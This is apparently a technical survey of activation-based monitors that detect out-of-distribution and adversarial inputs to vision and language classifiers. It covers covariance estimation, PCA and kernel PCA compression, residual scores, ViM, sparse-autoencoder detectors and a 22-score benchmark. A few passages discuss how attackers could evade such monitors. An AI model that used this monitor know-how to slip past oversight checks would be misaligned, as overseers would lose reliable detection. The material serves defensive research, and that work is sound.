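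None of the tests of RLT, ViTGuard or Protego compares the best layer for detecting attacks with the best layer for detecting new classes on the same transformer. Tests of MACS, a monitor that combines 25 layers, include four attacks, but it is still unknown whether a single ViT block could detect both attacks and new classes. There is reason to doubt it, because Lee and colleagues' detector for convolutional networks became worse at finding OOD images when they tuned it on adversarial ones.

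## Why compress activations before scoring them?

A covariance matrix for all 151,296 activations of one ViT-B/16 block would have about 11.4 billion distinct entries, but ImageNet has only 1.28 million training images. Builders therefore compress the activations first, often by keeping only the class token. The covariance matrix for its 768 activations has 768 × 769 / 2 = 295,296 distinct entries, which can be estimated reliably from a large training set but not from the images of a single class.

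CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. Measured around their mean, the activations from 500 images vary in at most 499 independent directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 269 of the 768 directions. The covariance matrix for a single class therefore has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance requires one.

One solution is to share a single covariance matrix across all the classes, as Lee and colleagues did, so that 50,000 images can be used to estimate it. Another is to compress each image's activations to 50 numbers. A separate matrix for each class then has 50 × 51 / 2 = 1,275 distinct entries, and 500 images are enough to make the estimated matrix invertible.

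Sharing assumes that every class varies in the same way. Linderman and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, checked this on the ViT-B/16 features of ImageNet's thousand classes and found that the classes differ by more than chance would explain. They then gave each class its own covariance matrix, using a statistical model that pulls each estimate towards the shared one. These are the AUROC values on near OOD images:

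| Normal data | Training images per class | Features | Shared covariance | Covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 512 | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 512 | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| ImageNet | About 1,280 | 768 | 79.3% | 70.7% |

Separate matrices helped only on CIFAR-10, which has about ten images per class for every feature. This ratio only partly explains the results, because separate matrices did more harm on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class for every feature. The networks also differed, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ViT for ImageNet. A simpler model did better on ImageNet by keeping the main directions of the shared matrix and estimating only a variance along each direction for each class, which takes 768,000 numbers instead of 295 million. Its AUROC was 80.6% on near OOD images, but on far OOD images its 90.9% was below the shared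 matrix's 92.7%.

### Why small variances dominate the distance

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the problem easier to see. It finds the direction in which the training activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If $y_i$ is an input's deviation from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the training variance in that direction, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

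$$d^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

When the variances are estimated correctly, each direction adds 1 on average to a normal input's score. A direction with a tiny share of the total variance therefore counts as much as the direction with the largest share, and the same percentage error in its variance affects the score just as much.

With few training inputs, PCA underestimates the smallest variances because it picks out the directions in which the sample happens to vary least. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 768 directions. With $n$ training inputs, the smallest estimated variance is close to $(1-\sqrt{768/n})^2$, which is about 0.015 for 1,000 inputs. A new normal input one true standard deviation from the mean in that direction then adds about 65 to the squared distance instead of 1. With 50,000 inputs, the smallest estimate is about 0.77 and the same input adds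 about 1.3.

More data doesn't help when the activations themselves are redundant. A ViT's final layer normalization always creates some redundancy. It centres the class token's values, so one fixed weighted sum of the 768 penultimate features is the same for every image, and any variance measured in that sum is rounding error.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found variances as small as $10^{-12}$ in the features of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. A deviation of only 0.001 in a direction with that variance adds $0.001^2/10^{-12}$, or one million, to the squared distance, while all 768 directions together should add about 768 for a normal input. This can inflate the scores of new inputs that deviate slightly more than the training data. Yoo and colleagues warn that it could also magnify errors in the estimated mean, but this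 is less likely to cause trouble because the mean is usually very accurate in directions where the data hardly vary.

### What each form of reduction discards

| Reduction | What remains | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The class token's 768 numbers | Whatever attention has not passed from the other tokens to the class token |
| Mean over tokens | 768 averages | Position, and differences between tokens |
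| PCA | The directions of greatest training variance | Deviations in all other directions |
| Kernel PCA | The main patterns of similarity to the training examples | Finer patterns, and how far away a very distant input lies |
| Random projection | Random mixtures of all the activations | A random part of every deviation |

Averaging across tokens is a poor choice for detecting small local anomalies. If an attack changes four of 197 tokens, the mean moves by only about 2% of the average change in those four.

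PCA can remove the deviation that makes an input strange. In the earlier example of two neurons with a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 1.9 along the direction in which both rise together and 0.1 along the other. Keeping only the first direction preserves 95% of the variance. But the odd point (1, −1) lies entirely along the second direction, so its squared distance falls from 20 to 0, while the ordinary point (1, 1) keeps its squared distance of 1.05. Some monitors therefore score the part that PCA discards.

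Kernel PCA first measures how similar an input is to each training example, then applies PCA to these similarities. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 at a distance of $\sigma$ and 0.01 at $3\sigma$. The method can follow curved patterns that no flat subspace fits. Very distant inputs have almost no similarity to any training example, so they all end up at nearly the same point. If the kernel is the ordinary dot product, the result is ordinary PCA.

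Random projection multiplies the activations by a fixed random matrix and needs no training data. With 50 outputs and suitable rescaling, the squared distance between two inputs typically stays within about 20% of its original value. However, each output mixes directions of high and low variance, so ordinary variation can hide a small but unusual deviation. Using several projections makes the result depend less on any one random matrix. TRUSTED uses many projections that each keep a single number, and Linderman and colleagues mention a detector that combines models fitted to different random projections. Projection directions can also come from the layer's own weights, as in the 25-layer monitor MACS.

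### How many components to keep

The usual rule is to keep enough components to explain a chosen share of the training variance. If the variances are 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1, the first three components explain 95% and the first four explain 99%. The calculation needs only normal data, but someone has to choose the share. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* tunes it between 85% and 99% for kernel PCA.

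That 2025 analysis also tunes how many training examples the kernel uses for comparison, from 2,000 to 5,000. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) uses a fixed rule instead of tuning. It computes the shared covariance matrix around the class means and normally keeps 99% of the variance. It keeps only 95% if the last component needed to reach 95% still has more than 1% of the largest variance, because with such a long tail, keeping 99% could include many noisy directions. In the example with five variances, the third is 15, or 30% of the largest, so the rule keeps three components. The monitor then computes the Mahalanobis distance using only those three.

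They tested this on three ViT-B/16 image encoders pretrained with captions. With ImageNet as the normal data, far-OOD AUROC for the three encoders rose from 77.4% to 82.5%, from 85.6% to 90.5% and from 82.8% to 90.6%. Near-OOD AUROC rose by two or three points. With CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of breast cancer microscope images, the gains were about one point at most, and one result fell slightly.

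A shortage of data can't explain the large gains, because they came on ImageNet, which has more than enough images to estimate 295,296 entries. Bolluyt and Comaniciu's explanation is that a particular dataset uses only some of the directions in a general-purpose encoder, and the distance magnifies noise in the rest. Their comparison includes only Euclidean distance and the plain Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein's normalization, which they didn't test, also helped a ViT pretrained on captions, so some of the improvement might be possible without dropping any directions.

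### One size for every layer?

Keeping the same number of components at every layer may suit some layers better than others. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and applied PCA to the last token's activations. They found that early layers needed more components than late layers to explain the same share of the variance. If the same is true of a classifier, 50 components would preserve less of the variance in an early layer than in a late one.

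This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from a single PCA fitted to all the layers together. Activations grow with depth in this model, so the late layers largely determine the main directions. An early layer could vary along only a few directions and still appear spread out, because those directions may differ from the ones PCA found. Fitting a separate PCA to each layer would show whether this happens. Until then, someone building a monitor can choose the share of variance to keep, instead of the number of components, and check how many components each layer needs.

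### Text classifiers with less training data

Fine-tuning can itself concentrate the activations in a few directions. Podolskiy and colleagues studied a RoBERTa classifier for the 150 kinds of request in CLINC150 in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. After fine-tuning, the activations for each class lay close to their class mean, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. The class means were nearly at right angles to one another and almost equal in length. Because the activations cluster around 150 means, they lie close to a subspace of at most 149 dimensions, out of the 768 available.

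They compared the full distance with two variants. The marginal distance ignores the classes and measures from the mean $\mu$ of all the training data. The partial distance leaves out the first components and starts the sum at component $N$. Combining both changes gives

$$d^2_N(x) = \sum_{i=N}^{768} \frac{y_i^2(x-\mu)}{\lambda_i}.$$

With all the training data, the variants differed little from the full distance, which reached an AUROC of 98.4% on CLINC150, compared with 97.1% for MSP. With less training data, the partial and marginal variants were more stable, and the marginal distance degraded least. With a tenth of the data, each class mean depends on only ten requests, a problem the marginal distance avoids by using one mean for all the data.

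The stability of the partial distance is harder to explain. Unlike ordinary PCA compression, the partial distance removes the directions of greatest variance and keeps those with small variances, which are the hardest to estimate. Unfamiliar requests may deviate so strongly in these low-variance directions that rough estimates are good enough.

These tests still used far more data than many developers have. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples per class from ROSTD, a collection of assistant requests in 12 classes. Computing the covariance from the same 60 examples gave an AUROC of 85.0%. Computing it from about 30,000 examples, with the same network, raised the AUROC to 98.9%. The network had therefore learned useful features from 60 examples, and the poor covariance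 estimate caused most of the shortfall in AUROC.

Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples. Talur and colleagues attribute the poor results with 60 examples to the covariance matrix having no inverse, but a 768 by 768 matrix computed from 400 examples has no inverse either. In both cases they used a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions with zero variance. This in effect compresses the activations by accident, and the sample size determines how many directions remain. Sixty examples leave at most 59 directions, which seem to be too few or too badly estimated.

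Their remedy keeps all 768 directions but raises the smallest variances. This method, called shrinkage, mixes the estimated matrix $\Sigma$ with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{768}\,I.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value they used, a direction with zero estimated variance receives a tenth of the average variance. The table shows AUROC with five training examples per class:

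| Normal data | Training examples | Ordinary covariance | Shrinkage | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% | 93.0% |
| SNIPS, 5 classes | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 85.1% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.1% |

Shrinkage helps most when data are scarcest. With 1,500 examples from CLINC150, it made no difference (96.1% with and without it). Using only each feature's variance and ignoring correlations worked nearly as well as shrinkage in most of these tests, which suggests that 60 examples provide little information about correlations.

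The Ledoit-Wolf formula calculates $\alpha$ from the normal data, so it needs no tuning on outlier examples. Its results were almost identical to those with $\alpha = 0.1$. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) still applies the method, using it on a shared covariance matrix in an object detector. If a small sample is the only problem, shrinkage is simpler than PCA and doesn't remove any direction completely.

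### Detecting word-substitution attacks

Yoo and colleagues used compression to detect attacks that replace words in a text until the classifier changes its label. They tested four attack methods on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. Their monitor uses kernel PCA to reduce the 768 features from the classifier's penultimate layer to 100, then fits a Gaussian distribution to each class without needing any attacked texts. An input is suspicious if its probability density is low under the distribution of its predicted class.

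The second step makes the Gaussian less sensitive to unusual training examples. For instance, the values −1, 0, 1 and 12 have a mean of 3 and a variance of about 37, so a new value of 6 has a squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance, of only 0.25. Without the 12, the mean is 0, the variance is 1 and the same measure is 36. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method excludes such outliers in many dimensions. It searches for the subset of training examples that fills the smallest volume, and computes the mean and covariance from that subset. By default, the subset contains slightly more than half of the examples. Compression makes this search practical, because MCD becomes slow and unreliable when there are many dimensions.

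Results on IMDB film reviews separate the effects of the steps. These are AUROC values averaged over the four attacks:

| Monitor | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian on all 768 features | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary PCA to 100 components | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Kernel PCA to 100 components | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Kernel PCA and MCD | 97.1% | 98.1% |

Ordinary PCA accounted for less than half of the total gain with either classifier. Replacing it with kernel PCA added about 1.5 points for both, and MCD added slightly less than one point. Sample size wasn't the main obstacle. The researchers fitted the monitor to 8,000 reviews in two classes, and the roughly 4,000 reviews per class were about five times the number of features.

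These steps helped less consistently on other datasets. On AG News headlines, kernel PCA raised the average AUROC from 92.5% to 95.5%, but adding MCD then lowered AUROC for two of the attacks and raised it for the other two. On SST-2's short film reviews, kernel PCA raised the average from 79.9% to 84.0%, and MCD raised it to 85.9%. On Yelp reviews, the Gaussian on all 768 features averaged 95.2% with RoBERTa but only 66.9% with BERT, while the complete monitor reached 96% with both. Compression and a robust estimate can therefore prevent an occasional severe failure, even where they usually help only a little.

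Yoo and colleagues fixed the number of components at 100 in all the main experiments. They tried other values on attacked IMDB reviews and found a wide range worked well. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from outlier examples and covers one attack on one classifier.

The advantage shrank when the attacker kept changing words until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. Against this stronger version of one attack on RoBERTa, the monitor's AUROC fell from 98.6% to 92.9%, and the AUROC of the Gaussian on all features fell from 94.0% to 90.4%. An attacker with full access to the model could evade the monitor, but the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and were further from the original meaning.

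Kernel PCA normally compares every training example with every other, which takes 64 million similarities for 8,000 examples and 1.6 trillion for the whole of ImageNet. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao et al., 2025) avoids this by comparing inputs with a small set of landmark examples, or by using random cosine functions that approximate the kernel. It also divides each feature vector by its length before applying a Gaussian kernel, because the different lengths of normal and out-of-distribution vectors would otherwise distort the comparison with the training mean. Müller and Hein use the same normalization to improve the Mahalanobis distance.

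To handle unusual training examples without leaving them out, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance for each new input. It does this only outside the main directions of variation, so that the correction doesn't disturb what the classifier has learned about its classes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder expands activations instead of compressing them. This small network converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the nonzero ones. Researchers use it because single features are often easier to interpret than single activations. But the longer list makes the covariance problem worse. A full covariance matrix for 32,768 features would have about 537 million distinct entries, so monitors usually treat the features as independent or just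 count them.

EleutherAI tried both approaches on the "quirky" version of Llama 3.1 8B, using activations from layers 23 and 29. One score was a Mahalanobis distance that ignored correlations between features, and the other was the number of active features that had never been active in the training data. Both performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations, so they also did poorly on most tasks other than arithmetic. An autoencoder computes its features from the same activations, so it can only make existing information about the input easier to use. EleutherAI had also trained the autoencoder on the original Llama model, before the fine-tuning that produced the quirks, so it may have had no features for them.

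Sparse features did better than raw activations in a test where the type of image changed. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for a model that answers questions about images. Its autoencoders have 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time. SAEgis uses 100 attacked images to find the 256 features that respond most to attacks, then flags any image that activates too many of them. The comparison method checks whether an image's raw activations are closer to the average for clean images or the average for attacked ones.

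SAEgis, which uses sparse features, and the method using raw activations both combined three layers. When the training and test images came from the same collection, the average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was 97.3% for SAEgis and 98.0% for raw activations. When the test images came from a different collection, such as medical scans instead of photographs, SAEgis scored 94.4% and raw activations 82.2%. The drop came almost entirely from false alarms on clean images. The two methods also use different decision rules, so the sparse features may not explain the whole difference.

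SAEgis needs outlier examples to choose its features. Scoring images by the autoencoder's reconstruction error wouldn't need them, but that error was almost the same for clean and attacked images. Counting active features might also avoid the need for outlier examples, since *At the Edge of Understanding* finds that typos and jailbreak prompts cause language models to activate more features. The count wouldn't work with an autoencoder like the one in SAEgis, which always keeps the same number of features active.

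## Does the signal lie in the main directions of variation or outside them?

PCA compression keeps the part of an activation that lies in the principal subspace, the few directions in which the training data vary most, and drops the rest, called the residual. Other monitors instead use the size of the residual as the anomaly score.

Both approaches start from the same projection. Let $h$ be an input's feature vector, $\mu$ the mean of the training features, and $P$ a matrix whose columns are the $k$ main directions. The projection keeps

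$$\hat h = PP^{\top}(h-\mu)+\mu .$$

Filtering replaces $h$ with $\hat h$ and then computes an ordinary score from it, such as the energy score or the Mahalanobis distance. Like ASH and SCALE, it edits the features before scoring them, but it takes its directions from the training data. Residual scoring, which Fang and colleagues use in its simplest form as a baseline, measures the distance between the features and their projection. This distance is the reconstruction error:

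$$e(h) = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert .$$

A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a network has three features, each with a mean of zero. Across the training data, the first two vary widely and the third hardly varies, so the first two span the subspace. The classifier has two classes, whose logits equal the first and second features.

| Input | Features | After filtering | Energy score | Reconstruction error |
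|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (3, 2, 0.1) | (3, 2, 0) | −3.31 | 0.1 |
| Anomaly A | (3, 2, 0.3) | (3, 2, 0) | −3.31 | 0.3 |
| Anomaly B | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | −0.84 | 0.1 |

Filtering makes anomaly A identical to the normal input, so no score computed afterwards can separate them. However, A's reconstruction error is three times that of the normal input. Anomaly B has an ordinary reconstruction error and stands out only because of its low logits, which give it a higher energy.

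### ViM combines the residual with the logits

A monitor that uses both kinds of evidence can catch A and B. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, turn the residual into the logit of an extra, "virtual" class that stands for anomalies. They first move the origin of the feature space to the point where the logits are zero, or as close to zero as possible. PCA around this origin gives the principal subspace, and $r(x)$ is the part of the shifted features outside it. The virtual logit is

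$$\ell_0(x) = \alpha\,\lVert r(x)\rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average highest logit in training}}{\text{average } \lVert r\rVert \text{ in training}} .$$

The factor $\alpha$ brings the residual to the scale of the logits. Without it, a small residual would have almost no effect in the softmax. The anomaly score is the softmax probability of the virtual class:

$$\mathrm{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\ell_0(x)}}{e^{\ell_0(x)}+\sum_c e^{z_c(x)}} .$$

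This ranks inputs in the same order as $\ell_0(x)+E(x)$, the virtual logit plus the energy score. In the example, suppose the highest logit averages 3 in training and the residual averages 0.1, so that $\alpha$ is 30. ViM then gives 0.42 for the normal input, 0.997 for A and 0.90 for B.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on ImageNet classifiers with four OOD datasets. BiT, in the first column, is a convolutional network related to ResNet, and the other three models are transformers.

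| Score | BiT | ViT-B/16 | Swin | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.3% | 89.4% | 87.6% | 79.5% |
| Energy | 78.5% | 94.9% | 87.8% | 72.8% |
| Residual alone | 84.1% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.6% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 85.0% |
| ViM | 90.9% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 85.3% |

ViM has the highest average AUROC on all four networks, but on the ViT and DeiT it leads the Mahalanobis distance by only 0.2 points. The Mahalanobis distance already includes the residual, because it gives low-variance directions as much weight as the main ones. For the ViT, Wang and colleagues kept 512 of the 768 directions in the subspace, so the other 256 contribute about a third of a normal input's squared Mahalanobis distance.

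How well the residual works also depends on the anomaly. With BiT, the residual alone detected textures with an AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 81.1% for energy. On photographs of plants, the residual scored 76.8% and energy 84.5%. The plant images had the smallest average residual of the four datasets (4.65, against 8.16 for textures), so they resembled anomaly B more than A. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where a Gaussian model of the features was good at detecting far OOD inputs and the energy score was good at detecting near OOD inputs.

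Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit of a residual score to the information that the linear head discards. BiT's head maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 directions have no effect on the logits. This explanation doesn't work for an ImageNet ViT, whose head maps 768 features to 1,000 logits, because one could generally recover the features from the logits. Information is lost only when a score such as energy reduces those logits to one number. But a CIFAR-10 head has ten logits, so it ignores at least 758 of a ViT's 768 directions and leaves more for a residual score to add.

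ViM can also do worse than the logits alone. Yang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 77.4% for ViM on a different ViT-B/16, compared with 79.3% for energy and 79.9% for MSP. They had fitted ViM on 1% of the training images, but using all of them raised its average only to 78.1%. On Swin-B, ViM did much better than energy (89.6% compared with 84.0%).

### A residual relative to the classifier's weights

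Yang and colleagues split the features differently in their own monitor, CORE. If $w$ is the head's weight vector for the predicted class, the part of $h$ that doesn't affect that class's logit is

$$h_\perp = h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

The builder computes the average direction of $h_\perp$ for each class from training images. A new input's score is the cosine between its $h_\perp$ and the average for its predicted class, and a low score suggests an anomaly. This score alone reached 82.3% on the ViT and 88.2% on Swin-B, three to four points better than the energy score. Adding the energy score, with both put on a common scale, raised the results to 84.3% and 90.7%. The cosine alone did worse than the energy score on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100.

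Yang and colleagues describe $h_\perp$ as everything the classifier discards. This is an overstatement, because the logits of the other classes still depend on it. $h_\perp$ also spans 767 of the ViT's 768 dimensions, including nearly all the main directions of variation. CORE's results therefore show that the predicted class's logit misses useful information, but they don't show that this information lies outside the principal subspace.

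### Long and short feature vectors

The plain reconstruction error depends on both the direction of an input's features and their distance from the mean. Normal images often have longer feature vectors than OOD images. Suppose a normal image has a vector of length 20 and an error of 2, and an OOD image has a vector of length 8 and an error of 1.6. The normal image gets the higher anomaly score, although its error is only 10% of its vector's length, compared with 20% for the OOD image. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore divide the error by the length of the feature vector.

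After this division, it no longer matters which part the monitor measures. NeCo, another score they test, is the share of a vector's length that lies inside the principal subspace, $\lVert P^{\top}h\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$. If both scores use the same subspace and measure from the origin, the squares of the inside and outside shares add up to 1, so an input with a larger residual share has a smaller inside share and the two scores produce the same ranking. Filtering is different because it discards the residual without recording its size.

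Fang and colleagues apply the reconstruction error to kernel PCA. After normalizing the feature vector, they use a function $\Phi$ to convert it into a list of numbers whose dot products approximate the Gaussian kernel. Ordinary PCA on these lists gives a mean $\mu_\Phi$ and main directions $U$, and the score is

$$e_\Phi(h)=\lVert (I-UU^{\top})(\Phi(h)-\mu_\Phi)\rVert .$$

One version of $\Phi$ starts from the input's similarity to each of $M$ landmark examples:

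$$\Phi(h)=K^{-1/2}\,\big(k(h,h_1),\dots,k(h,h_M)\big)^{\top},$$

where $K$ contains the landmarks' similarities to one another. Fang and colleagues choose as landmarks the training examples with the lowest classifier confidence. Random sampling would place most landmarks where training data are dense and leave gaps near the edges. Normal inputs in those gaps would have large errors, which would force the builder to raise the threshold and accept more anomalies.

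An input unlike any landmark has a $\Phi(h)$ close to zero, so its error depends only on the training mean and could be small. Dividing each $h$ by its length limits how far apart two inputs can be, so a wide enough kernel avoids this problem. Fang and colleagues compared the approximate errors with those of exact kernel PCA on normal and OOD images and found little difference.

### Twenty-two scores on two kinds of network

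Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier published their benchmark in November 2025 and revised it in November 2026. Half of its 22 scores use the logits or class probabilities, and half use the penultimate features. The researchers computed them on 280 copies of VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways, and on 40 copies of a ViT pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned. The normal data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broad classes, and Tiny-ImageNet. They tuned the scores' settings, including the number of PCA components, using only normal images.

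They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far using four measures of distance between CLIP's representations of the images and classes. For the CIFAR classifiers, the other object collections were near, scenes from two collections and house numbers were mid, and textures and a third collection of scenes were far. For Tiny-ImageNet, only the house numbers were far. The researchers point out that CLIP's distances needn't match which images are difficult for a particular classifier. A classifier that relies on background colour could give a confident prediction for a "far" image with a familiar background.

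Within each test, they ranked the scores, then used statistical tests to find a top group with no significant differences between its members.

| OOD images | Frequent leaders on VGG-13 | Frequent leaders on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, highest logit, NNGuide | No clear pattern; PCA reconstruction error and ViM among the leaders |
| Mid | Energy, CTM, fDBD | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
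| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

On VGG-13, the energy score and the highest logit, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call margin-based, work best for near OOD. Scores based on the geometry of the features, such as CTM, fDBD and NNGuide, work best for far OOD. CTM is the highest cosine between the features and any class's weight vector. fDBD is the features' average distance to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others, divided by their distance from the training mean. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to confident training examples.

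On the ViT, reconstruction and residual scores are among the best for near, mid and far OOD. Kernel PCA performs best for mid OOD with three of the four normal datasets. Even pNML, which is grouped with the logit-based scores, partly measures the residual. It estimates how much updating the last layer on the new input could change the prediction, and this estimate is larger for features outside the main directions of the training data.

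Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier identified the leading groups of scores with many pairwise tests, without correcting for the number of tests. With a correction, all the original leaders stay in their groups, but the average group grows from 2.8 scores to 5.0. Scores just outside an original group may therefore be as good as those in it.

The ViT's pattern may also be limited to small datasets with few classes. The normalized Mahalanobis distance was rarely in a leading group in the main benchmark, but in a further test on 47 ImageNet models, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score.

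### AUGRC

The benchmark measures errors mainly by AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. The calculation sorts the inputs from most to least trusted and accepts them one by one. At each step, it counts the failures accepted so far as a share of all the inputs. AUGRC is the average of these shares, so lower values are better. In the OOD tests, every OOD image counts as a failure, and the researchers leave out normal images that the classifier gets wrong.

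Suppose a monitor ranks two normal and two OOD images in the order normal, OOD, normal, OOD. The shares are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which average 0.25. If both OOD images came last, the shares would be 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/2, which average about 0.19.

For a large test in which a share $p$ of the inputs are OOD, AUGRC is tied to AUROC by

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=p(1-p)(1-\mathrm{AUROC})+\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 .$$

The benchmark gives AUGRC in thousandths. If half the inputs are OOD, an improvement of 10 thousandths therefore equals 4 points of AUROC.

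### What filtering gains

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier filtered the features with either one subspace for all classes or a separate subspace for each class. In the second case, the monitor uses the subspace and mean of the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$\hat h_{\hat y}=P_{\hat y}P_{\hat y}^{\top}(h-\mu_{\hat y})+\mu_{\hat y}.$$

The table gives the average improvement in AUGRC, in thousandths. Negative values mean filtering made detection worse. The PCA reconstruction error already uses the shared subspace, so the table compares it only with the class subspace.

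| Network | Score | Shared subspace | Predicted class's subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Mahalanobis distance | 24.1 | 18.7 |
| VGG-13 | CTM | 0.34 | −0.67 |
| VGG-13 | fDBD | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| VGG-13 | PCA reconstruction error | – | 38.6 |
| ViT | PCA reconstruction error | – | 11.6 |
| ViT | GradNorm | 4.92 | 5.91 |
| ViT | Energy | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| ViT | Highest logit | 0.65 | −0.01 |

On VGG-13, the shared subspace improves the Mahalanobis distance by the equivalent of about 10 points of AUROC when half the inputs are OOD. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the subspace removes directions that mostly carry irrelevant variation. CTM and fDBD gain very little but fairly consistently, with CTM improving in 70 of 88 comparisons and fDBD in 67 of 96. Even with its large gain, the Mahalanobis distance doesn't reach any leading group.

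The largest gains on the ViT come from using the predicted class's subspace, but only for some scores. The PCA reconstruction error benefits most. It still measures what falls outside the subspace (the residual), but the class subspace describes normal inputs more precisely. This is evidence for measuring the residual more carefully rather than discarding it.

GradNorm also improves. It measures how strongly the last layer's weights would change if training pushed the output towards equal probabilities for all classes, and this change is usually larger for normal images. The shared subspace achieves 4.92 of the 5.91 improvement, so most of it doesn't depend on separate class subspaces. With the class subspace, GradNorm appears in four leading groups instead of one.

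For the ViT's logit-based scores, the shared subspace usually gives a small gain. Energy improved in 28 of 32 comparisons, by an average of about a quarter of a point of AUROC. Rényi entropy, which measures how widely the class probabilities are spread, is an exception. It lost 3.59 with the shared subspace, although the loss was not statistically significant, and gained 4.74 with the predicted class's subspace.

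Filtering an OOD image with the predicted class's subspace moves it towards the class that the classifier wrongly chose, which can make the image look more typical of that class and so harder to detect. This may be why filtering harms CTM and fDBD on VGG-13. The reconstruction error avoids this problem because it measures how far filtering moves the image.

### The neural collapse explanation

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the differences between the networks to neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's penultimate features for each class tend to cluster around the class mean. The class means spread out at equal angles, and each class's weight vector in the linear head lines up with its mean. Real networks show this to varying degrees.

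The two networks differ most clearly in how well the weights line up with the means. The benchmark's measure of misalignment, which is 0 for a perfect match, ranges from 0.03 to 0.13 on VGG-13 (average cosines of 0.94 to 0.98) and from 0.85 to 1.27 on the ViT (average cosines of 0.37 to 0.57). The features also cluster less tightly on the ViT, where the measure of spread is about 1.5 times as high as on VGG-13 for the three CIFAR datasets and about 18 times as high for Tiny-ImageNet.

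In a strongly collapsed network, normal features point almost exactly along a class's weight vector, so a cosine such as CTM separates them well from features that point elsewhere, and a single small subspace can hold all the classes. A fine-tuned ViT, however, may keep directions it learned for pretraining classes that are no longer in use. For example, if a network once distinguished dogs from wolves and foxes, its region for "dog" after fine-tuning may include all three. A photograph of a wolf could then have a high logit for "dog" and still lie along a direction where training photographs of dogs rarely lie. A reconstruction error might detect this, and a subspace fitted to one class could define that class's usual directions more precisely.

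The researchers call this explanation exploratory. Measures of collapse in the networks correlate with the ranking of the scores (0.70 among the ViTs), but this doesn't show that collapse causes the differences. A statistical model trained on VGG-13 used these measures to pick about eight promising scores for ResNet-18, another convolutional network, and beat every fixed choice of score. But for fine-tuned ViTs and ImageNet models, picking the same number of scores at random worked about as well.

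The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the transformer architecture, because only the ViT was pretrained. Its pretraining covered the classes of Tiny-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that serves as normal data in some tests and as near-OOD data in others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite earlier work in which transformers trained from scratch also collapsed less than convolutional networks, so architecture may contribute. Testing a convolutional network with the same pretraining and fine-tuning would help separate the effects of architecture and pretraining.

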